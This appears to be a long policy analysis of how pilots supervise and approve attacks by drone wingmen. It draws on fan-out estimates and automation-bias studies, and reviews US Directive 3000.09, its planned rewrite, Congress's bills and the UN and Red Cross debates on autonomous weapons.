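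Kendall said in July 2026 that pilots with drones were beating pilots without them in simulated battles and "not losing any manned fighters", according to Defense News (2026). In these simulators, people sit in cockpits whose sensors show both threats and friends. If no crewed fighter was lost, none was shot down by friendly fire. But Kendall did not mention airliners or neutral aircraft, and one can't tell from a battle's score whether the pilots examined each target before approving a shot.

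Live tests have involved fewer drones. The F-22 pilot in the October 2026 test directed only one. In 2022 an engineer at Raytheon, a US weapons maker, said that one pilot had been controlling four drones in a "combat-relevant mission", according to The Drive's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying*. He gave no figures for how well the pilot did.

The Emerald Flag exercise of December 2026 should add some evidence. The Air Force had published no results when its four drones reached Florida early that month, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, who runs operations for the unit preparing CCAs for service, had said in September that the drones' part would be "small". He expected the exercise to include the first live run through all the steps of a CCA attack, and wanted to learn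 basic things such as whether the "target" button worked. With only four drones, the exercise can test the button and the radio, but not the workload of a pilot with eight drones.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. They call the answer the fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced in 2003. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to its best. Then:

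vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can handle while leaving the first alone, and adding 1 includes the first robot.

Suppose a drone in transit can fly for 60 seconds without attention, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to check it and send a new order. The pilot can then supervise an estimated 60/15 + 1, or five, drones. During an attack, the same drone might need attention after 10 seconds, and the pilot might need 20 seconds to examine a target. The estimate falls to 10/20 + 1, or 1.5, which in practice means one drone. These times are assumptions, but an attack is likely to shorten the time a drone can go without attention and lengthen the time the pilot must spend on it. A pilot could therefore set out with five drones and be able to supervise only one of them properly during the attack.

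A single drone in a fight can overload the pilot even if the others are quiet. Under a rule from Crandall and colleagues, an operator can manage a mixed group only if each robot can be left alone for as long as it takes to deal with all the others. An attacking drone can be left alone for 10 seconds, but sending a new route to a drone in transit takes 15, so the pilot gets back to the attacking drone five seconds too late.

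Fan-out is an upper limit, and several things lower the number in practice. The formula assumes that the robots work independently, so the operator can deal with them in turn, but drones in one formation will often meet the enemy together. If four drones each send the pilot a target to approve at the same moment, and each target takes 20 seconds to examine, the pilot decides on the last one after 80 seconds. An enemy jet closing at 600 metres a second would be 48 km nearer by then.

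The formula also assumes that the operator has nothing else to do. In the transit example, each drone needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75. A pilot who spends half the time flying the fighter has about 37 seconds left for drones, enough for two instead of five. Operators also need a few seconds to remember what a drone was doing each time they return to it, and the estimate will be too high if designers leave those seconds out of the interaction time.

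People are also poor judges of how long a machine can be left alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further the operator falls short of the theoretical number of robots, and the two most common versions of the formula overestimated the actual number in the paper's experiment. A pilot who underestimates how long drones can manage alone would waste time on ones that don't need help, and a pilot who overestimates it would return to them too late.

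The estimate's biggest omission for approving attacks is the quality of the decision. A pilot who stops examining targets and presses "approve" every time might cut the interaction time from 20 seconds to 5. The estimated number of drones the pilot can supervise would double from 1.5 to 3, even though the supervision had become worthless.

Civilian and laboratory figures need the same caution. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version of the formula to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 inspection drones for a study. The pilots had to launch recharged drones, adjust routes and take over manually after a collision warning or the loss of satellite navigation. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots. It adds that one person can command more robots by giving several of them the same order, because each then takes less of the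 operator's time. A single order works for a task such as searching a valley, but not for examining four unrelated targets.

### Pilots judging what a drone proposes

The experiment closest to the consent step took place at the French air force academy. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, put 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit, where they flew low for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a drone sent a picture with a statement about where the target lay relative to a landmark, and the crew member had up to ten seconds to mark the statement correct or incorrect. Half the statements were wrong.

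In the first test, the participants got about half the answers wrong, which is no better than guessing. Eighteen then practised the task for 45 minutes on an ordinary computer. On the next day's flight, their error rate fell from 48 to 25 per cent, and their average answer time fell from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds. Among the 22 who had no practice, the error rate fell only from 51 to 43 per cent.

The participants were about 24 years old on average, and experienced fighter pilots might do better. But real approvals are likely to be harder than the participants' task, which was only to check a position, not to decide whether somebody was an enemy. A combat pilot could also easily face more than one question every 90 seconds. Both groups rated the second flight as less demanding than the first by a similar amount, so an air force that relied on pilots' own sense of how well they were coping could miss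 a large difference in accuracy.

Even an imperfect check can reduce the share of attacks that are mistakes, though it also rejects some valid targets. Suppose a drone proposes 100 targets, of which 95 are valid. If it attacked them all, 5 per cent of the attacks would be mistakes. A pilot who judges one in four wrongly, as the trained group did, would approve about 71 of the valid targets and one of the five false ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the attacks would then be mistakes, but 24 valid targets would be rejected. A pilot who guesses would approve half of the valid targets and half of the false ones, so the share of mistakes would stay at 5 per cent and half the valid targets would be rejected.

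Pilots can also lose track of their own drones. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) had five military helicopter pilots assign tasks to as many as seven drones in a simulator. At intervals, the researchers asked for a particular drone and timed how long the pilot's eyes took to find it on the map. The typical time rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 with three. With more drones it stayed roughly level, but the results varied more. With so few pilots, these differences could be due to chance. However, pilots also sometimes looked first at the wrong drone, often one they had just been using. In combat, a pilot who acted on that mistake might send permission to fire to the wrong aircraft.

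In an older study, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor either three or five drones, and they did significantly worse with five.

### Too much trust and too little

The 100-target example assumes that the pilot's mistakes are unrelated to the drone's. In practice, a pilot who sees "hostile" on a screen may be more inclined to see the aircraft as hostile. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to miss something because the machine gave no warning, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

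In a well-known 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time. Students without the computer noticed the same problems 97 per cent of the time, although both groups had the same working gauges.

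Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to a drone strike in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether they showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their answers in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Some deference was reasonable because they had only glimpsed the images, and a pilot who glances at a blurred picture from a drone's camera would be in much the same position.

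People with military training may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Everyone made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and they matched their trust more closely to how good the advice was.

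That is encouraging for armed forces but limited evidence about combat. The cadets answered a voluntary survey that typically took 12 minutes, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Nobody was flying or under fire. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. They had also considered that officers might be more biased because speed matters so much to them.

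Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A pilot whose drone is right 99 times in 100 gets little practice at rejecting its proposals and has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

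The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes shootdown as an example, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. Their claim goes further than the Navy's finding about the airliner's climb, but in both accounts the crew had correct information from a computer and acted on a mistaken belief instead.

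Pilots need to know where a particular program tends to fail, such as with aircraft seen from behind, so that they can use their few seconds of checking on those cases. An air force can't solve both problems by telling pilots to trust the software more, or to trust it less, because the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 needed to doubt their computer and the crew of the Vincennes needed to believe theirs.

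### A hurried approval or a considered order

A supervisor who has to approve attacks too quickly can no longer judge them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns of people who stay in the process but can't examine anything, because they are rushed, have no access to the underlying data or work for an institution that rewards speed. Its main example is reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved targets suggested by software in as little as twenty seconds, mostly checking that the person was a man. Kahn and colleagues think this reporting was probably wrong and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose that level.

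Commanders who pre-authorise attacks make the main decision earlier, so the practical choice may be between a hurried approval at the time of the attack and a considered order given some hours before, each with different drawbacks.

A person who approves an attack at the last moment may have no time to consult anyone, but can use information that didn't exist when the attack was planned. Even a poor view can reveal a bus beside the target or an aircraft that has lowered its wheels to land. The trained French aircrew were wrong a quarter of the time, yet a check of that quality could still prevent most of a drone's mistakes. Late approval also limits the damage from a bad decision to one weapon, whereas a badly written order can cause the same mistake repeatedly. The drone also holds fire if the pilot is too busy to answer.

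When a commander has several hours to work on an order, analysts can compare satellite pictures with other intelligence, a lawyer can object, and staff can find out which airliners or friendly patrols will be in the area. Nobody is in danger while they discuss it, and the written order records what the commander knew and permitted. A pilot with ten seconds to approve an attack has no time for any of this. A rushed approval makes the pilot answerable for a decision that the software largely made, and it may encourage everyone else to check less carefully because they assume the pilot will catch any error.

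The advance order depends on people having several hours to prepare and using them, unlike the hurried planners of the strike at Minab. The late approval depends on the pilot being able to see the mistake. The pilot might spot a bus on a road, but probably wouldn't recognize a damaged allied aircraft with a broken transponder unless someone sent more than the drone's own data. The late check is therefore most useful where the situation can change in the last few minutes and the pilot's display would show the change. Where little changes, or the pilot would see only a label, several hours of preparation are likely to prevent more mistakes.

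Commanders can set strict limits in advance and still require a pilot to approve each attack. They have to choose between the two only when the communications link fails or when there are too many targets for anyone to look at.

### Ways to help the supervisor

One remedy is to ask the pilot for fewer decisions, and at better times. A drone could propose a whole enemy formation while still far away, so that the pilot made one judgement in 40 seconds instead of four in ten seconds each. The software could hold back requests that can wait, or send some to an air battle manager who isn't flying. The drawback of asking earlier is a longer wait between consent and attack.

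Lt. Gen. David Harris, then head of the Air Force's planning office, described another idea in 2024. The system might detect that a pilot was tired after a long flight and give the drone more autonomy (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Will Unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mean Airmen Need New AFSCs?*, 2024). This makes sense for navigation and formation flying, but for weapons it would relax supervision just when the supervisor was least able to notice a mistake. Passing the approvals to someone rested would be safer.

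Better controls also save time. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026) reports that a General Atomics executive admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. The F-22 test of February 2026 replaced the tablet with software that ran on the fighter. Pilots could use the time saved to look at the target, but only if the display showed it.

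A useful display would show the grounds for an identification as well as the label. It might show that two sensors indicate the same type of aircraft, that it took off from an enemy base and that nobody has checked its transponder. It should also list what the sensors cannot detect, such as the soldiers' strobes in Zabul. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) found some support for this approach. They had 30 people choose between plans that a software agent proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. People chose better when they were shown the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and they did not report a higher workload.

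Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some people either form their own opinion before seeing a computer's advice or wait for the advice to appear. Those people were less likely to follow bad advice than people who received it with an explanation, but they liked the system less. A drone could likewise send the picture first and its assessment a few seconds later. That would help on a slow patrol over the sea but not in defending against a missile.

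Training has the best direct evidence, because the French aircrew cut their errors by about half after 45 minutes of practice. The second test came only a day later and used the same kind of question, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to other judgements. Penney argued in 2022 that teamwork with humans would matter more to CCAs in combat than their weapons and sensors, and she urged the Air Force to involve pilots early (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Kendall expects trust to build through simulators and exercises, and worries that the Air Force might "retreat" after early setbacks.

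Trust is useful only if the software is reliable, so pilots should also practise with drones that make mistakes. Airports test their X-ray operators in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording who spots them. An air force could add mistaken attack proposals to simulated missions and measure how many each pilot approves. Doing this in combat would be reckless, but doing it in simulators would give commanders an error rate before the first real mission.

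People can learn from records of real flights. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has given the Air Force's CCA unit a prototype called ARCADE, which lets pilots ask questions about a drone's flight data after a mission, much as they would question a human pilot. Pilots could work out the answers from the raw data, but they may have dozens of questions, and ARCADE is meant to save them time. The laboratory acknowledges that ARCADE, like other programs built on large language models, can make things up, so investigators of a mistaken attack would still need the raw data.

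The records should cover the human as well as the drone. They could include what was on the display, how long the pilot looked at it and how often the pilot rejected a proposed attack. If a squadron approved 300 proposals in a row, at two seconds each, its commander would have good reason to think that nobody was checking them.

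## What law and policy require, and how they are changing

Hurried approval is a poor safeguard, but no published US rule sets a minimum time for the decision. US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves officials to decide what is appropriate for each weapon. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the policy in June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 version still applies, as far as outsiders can tell.

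### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The US government explained the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the paper called the term flexible because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander who names a type of radar, draws a box on a map and sets a time limit has made many of those decisions.

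US policy does not ban weapons that fire without a person's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service, although some news reports have claimed that it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy's 2023 revision, also told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. One said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive defines a class of weapons that can attack without further human input and sets out how the armed forces can get approval for them, which would be pointless if a person had to permit every shot.

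Most of the directive's requirements concern design and testing. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must also complete each attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request new instructions from the operator.

This rule also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, and it partly settles what a drone should do if its link fails just after a pilot has approved an attack. The drone may continue if it can still attack the bomber when and where the pilot intended. If the bomber has left the area, the drone has to stop because it cannot contact the pilot for further approval.

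The operator's controls must show clearly which actions the person has to take and which the system will take by itself. If properly enforced, this requirement would prevent a design in which one order both readies a weapon and lets it fire, as one did with a Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003.

Testers must also check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. If the changes were small, automated tests might make it possible to reprogram a drone between its morning and evening flights, as officers hoped in 2022. A new way of operating, such as attacking a category of target without human approval, would need its own tests.

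The Department of Defense accepts that some mistakes will happen. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this doesn't mean never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so an error rate accepted for one weapon might be rejected for another.

### The senior review and its exemptions

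Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the tests include possible enemy actions, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

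Four kinds of weapon don't need it:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

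The exemptions for supervised weapons cover attacks on equipment but not on people. An operator must also be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's automatic gun qualifies when it fires at a missile and a sailor can switch it off. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review, and they must allow for human judgement.

Congress has added reporting requirements. If the Pentagon changes the directive, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver. But senior officials have not said publicly whether the United States has developed such weapons, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review is in practice.

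### Two drones under the directive

A drone wingman that gets a human's approval before each shot is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review, as long as it has no mode for firing without that approval. The review covers weapons with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes". If the manufacturer adds a setting that lets the drone attack any aircraft of a certain type without that approval, the whole weapon needs senior approval, even if the Air Force tells pilots to leave the setting off.

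The two drones with a thirty-minute permission to attack one type of tracking radar would be autonomous weapon systems under the directive. Under its glossary, a specific target group must be discrete, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and a type of target does not qualify, which rules out "every Type A radar in this box". The drones would therefore need senior approval both before development and before entering service. By the same definition, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon system, as is a drone told to shoot down whichever bombers of one type come through a valley.

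A modification that makes a weapon autonomous also needs approval, so the Air Force could not avoid the review by buying the drones as semi-autonomous weapons and changing the software later. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's targets, mission or surroundings need approval as well. Commanders in the field may not make such changes on their own authority.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles might offer a way around the review. A radar is equipment, and one guiding a missile towards a drone clearly threatens it. A lawyer could argue that a second drone, with a pilot watching, would be defending the first by attacking the radar. That argument is much weaker for drones sent ahead to hunt radars so that bombers can pass. It fails once jamming cuts the link, because the permission in the example still applies but nobody can stop the attack.

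Senior officials could still approve the radar mission without changing the directive. The stricter limit on CCAs comes from the Air Force's July 2026 promise that the aircraft will not fire autonomously. That promise covers only the Air Force's own aircraft, and the service could revise it much more easily than Congress could change a law.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not announce the change, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in June in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force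 to adopt completely autonomous systems".

That would be supervised engagement, which is looser control than the Air Force has promised for CCAs. But the chapter describes a possible future and does not authorize any unit to fire.

A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two positions are compatible if the official meant current practice and the doctrine describes a later period. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical. For decades, ships and Patriot batteries have had modes that fire without an order, so the claim about targets is true only if the Pentagon does not regard those systems as AI.

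The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for clear ethical guidelines for the armed forces but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. Several targeting experts hoped that more automation would prevent errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and alerting a person to anything odd. Such a check might have flagged the school at Minab without requiring anyone to give up the decision to attack.

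### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026 and which covers AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The updated directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The policy also requires rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems.

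The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An aircraft that attacks by itself while a pilot watches could meet that definition. The memorandum does not mention approval of each attack or order the Pentagon to remove the requirement for human judgement, so the rewrite could leave that requirement unchanged or loosen it considerably.

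A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) worried that a quick revision might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. In the questions that Senator Gallego's office (2026) released, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory. He also asked whether an enemy might cause an accident with such a weapon to make allies close their bases or airspace to American forces. That risk would apply to drone wingmen in Europe, where the US Air Force depends on other countries' airfields.

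Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, but there seems to be no public reply. He told NOTUS that war would become easier to start if AI took humans out of decisions to kill. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the new directive without releasing it. The law requires it to inform the defence committees but not the public, and the memorandum called for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions were public, so keeping the whole text secret would break with past practice.

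The rewrite could affect drone wingmen even if it keeps the phrase about human judgement. Officials could widen the exemptions, allow approvals at a lower level or change what counts as a specific target group. If a type of radar in a certain valley became a specific target group, an attack under the thirty-minute permission would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, though the drones would behave as before.

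The directive currently applies only to weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, so that the directive would cover it. Under the current rules, a program at a headquarters could pick a target and send its track to a drone, and a pilot could approve the shot after two seconds. The drone would count as semi-autonomous because an operator formally selected the target, even though the program had done nearly all the selecting.

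### Congress and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would put some limits on military AI. It would bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define that phrase any further than the directive does. It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, so that a future defence secretary could not drop them by signing a new directive. The Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Under the bill, a commander could still authorise attacks in advance.

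The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but in July a motion to begin debate, which needed 60 votes, failed by 50 to 46. The House passed a separate bill by 216 to 212 a week later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In mid-November staff from both chambers were still negotiating a compromise. If Congress hasn't passed one by 3 January 2027, the bills will expire and the work would start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November's elections. It is unclear whether the provisions on human judgement will survive in either case.

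On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the command's purpose as fixing a purchasing system that has fallen behind technology. The Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command begin work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo tasks the command with building affordable uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers.

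According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command without a new law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the broad budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cast doubt on whether the final bill would support the plan.

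None of the published plans changes who approves an attack, and it is unclear whether the command would have any say over the Air Force's CCAs. The command is likely to affect human control indirectly. Superiors will judge its commander largely by how fast drones reach the forces, so the commander will see a senior review that takes months as an obstacle. If the command also tests the drones, officers who want a weapon in service will be judging whether it is reliable. But a single organisation could collect reports from every service about mistakes and correct those mistakes sooner.

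### Anthropic and who sets the limits

Anthropic supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used them during the war with Iran. The company and the Pentagon fell out because Anthropic insisted on limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and a US appeals court upheld the decision, C4ISRNET reported around the beginning of October.

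The dispute was about general-purpose AI models, not the specialised software that flies drone wingmen, but it raised the question of whether a supplier may restrict how the armed forces use its product. NSPM-11 sides firmly with the government. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows and with limited exceptions.

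The government has a good case for wanting this control. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's board, and a pilot could die if a supplier switched off a drone's software during a battle. But suppliers often know best where their software fails, so a company that says its product isn't fit for a task may be warning of a technical problem as well as objecting on moral grounds. If an air force punishes companies for such warnings, it may hear fewer of them.

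One supplier's refusal to let its program choose targets would do little to limit CCAs, because the aircraft can run any vendor's software and the Air Force could switch to another company. Such limits would hold only if every capable supplier insisted on them or the government adopted them itself.

### Britain, Australia, NATO and China

British policy resembles the American directive. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this involvement could mean supervising the weapon as it worked or setting its limits beforehand. Britain has also said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but a drone with a commander's limits on area, time and target might not count as one. British policy therefore seems to allow pre-authorised attacks,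 at least on some missions.

In a 2019 paper for other governments, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". Its controls begin with design and legal review and continue through training, rules of engagement and checks after an attack. Approval at the moment of firing is only one way for people to exercise control, and the paper does not treat it as essential for every weapon. In 2023 Australia joined Britain, the United States and four other countries in proposing draft articles for the UN talks. The articles would ban autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. Suggested measures include limits on targets, area and duration.

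NATO has principles but no alliance-wide rule on who must approve a shot. Its 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, calls for human responsibility, traceable decisions and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each member applies its own law and rules of engagement. If a Norwegian pilot directed an American drone, both countries' rules could matter, and following the stricter ones might be the simplest way to satisfy both. NATO therefore has a practical reason to agree on a common rule if its members want to share drone wingmen.

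China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. The traits it listed in papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022 include no human control at any point in the mission, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn by itself beyond what people expect. A drone with a time limit and a recall command would probably fall outside that definition. In 2018 China called for a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them.

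Much less is certain about how Chinese commanders would control their uncrewed jets. China displayed several of these aircraft at a parade in September 2025, but an aircraft's appearance doesn't show who approves its attacks. China has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so claims that its drones will fire without human approval, or that officers will insist on approving every attack, are mostly guesses.

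### The UN talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Such votes put pressure on governments but do not bind them.

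The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 supported introducing binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* pointed out that any single member can block a decision.

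The members instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president said some governments had rejected the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity.

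The United States had wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to *Banner Brief*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that compared press reports from the conference. According to the newsletter, the Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but NPR counted France and Germany among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had used procedure to delay the talks, while the American delegates sought a text everyone could accept.

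A binding protocol in 2028 would not change US policy by itself. Protocols to the convention apply only to countries that accept them, and the United States could accept one only with the consent of two-thirds of its Senate. The experts' work could matter sooner by providing shared definitions that each country could copy into its own rules.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross has made the most specific proposal. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. In 2021 it set out limits for all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only for a restricted time and in a restricted area. They should operate where no civilians are present, and a person should be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. Before the Geneva conference,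 it called for binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

The proposal covers weapons that choose targets by themselves, so it would not affect a drone that waits for a person to select each target. Its effect on pre-authorised attacks would vary by mission. The table below applies both sets of rules to some examples and assumes that each attack is otherwise lawful. Neither the Pentagon nor the Red Cross has published such a comparison.

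| Pre-authorised attack | US directive of 2023 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flying at a crewed ship, with a sailor supervising | No senior review needed | Probably allowed |
| Tracking radar on an empty headland, with a pilot able to intervene | Possible after senior review | Probably allowed |
| The same radar after the link fails | Possible after senior review | Doubtful, since nobody can intervene |
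| Airport radar that sends data to a missile battery | Possible after senior review | Banned, since the radar is civilian by nature |
| Crewed bomber over an empty sea, with a pilot able to intervene | Possible after senior review | Probably allowed, though people are aboard |
| Enemy soldiers close to friendly troops | Possible after senior review | Banned |

The proposal sets no numerical limits on time or area, so negotiators would have to decide whether a thirty-minute search of a 30 km by 30 km box is narrow enough. Jamming would cause the most disagreement, because the Red Cross wants someone to be able to intervene, while air forces are most interested in pre-authorising attacks for when jamming makes that impossible.

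### Whether fixed rules would help

Supporters of binding rules want them before armed forces get used to looser control. Once an air force has bought thousands of drones, trained its crews and written plans that depend on automatic attacks, a new rule would require it to give up something it relies on. The US Army's complacency about Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 suggests that habits can also outlast the reasons for them.

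In an encouraging precedent, members of the same convention agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. But blinding lasers were never very important to anyone's war plans, and militaries may have more need for a drone that can keep fighting while the enemy jams its radio.

Opponents argue that rules would bind only the countries that obey them. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not tell by looking at a drone whether its software lets it choose targets. A government could follow the rules for years and load different software when a war starts. Restraint can also be fragile. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from it because of the threat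 from Russia. American officials also maintain that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and that automated targeting can reduce harm to civilians.

A country that obeys the rules while its enemy breaks them loses more in some missions than in others. When a radar is guiding a missile at a fighter, waiting seconds for a pilot to approve an attack on the radar can be a real disadvantage. A country would lose much less by refusing to let drones choose human targets near its own troops, because the software's mistakes there could kill its own soldiers.

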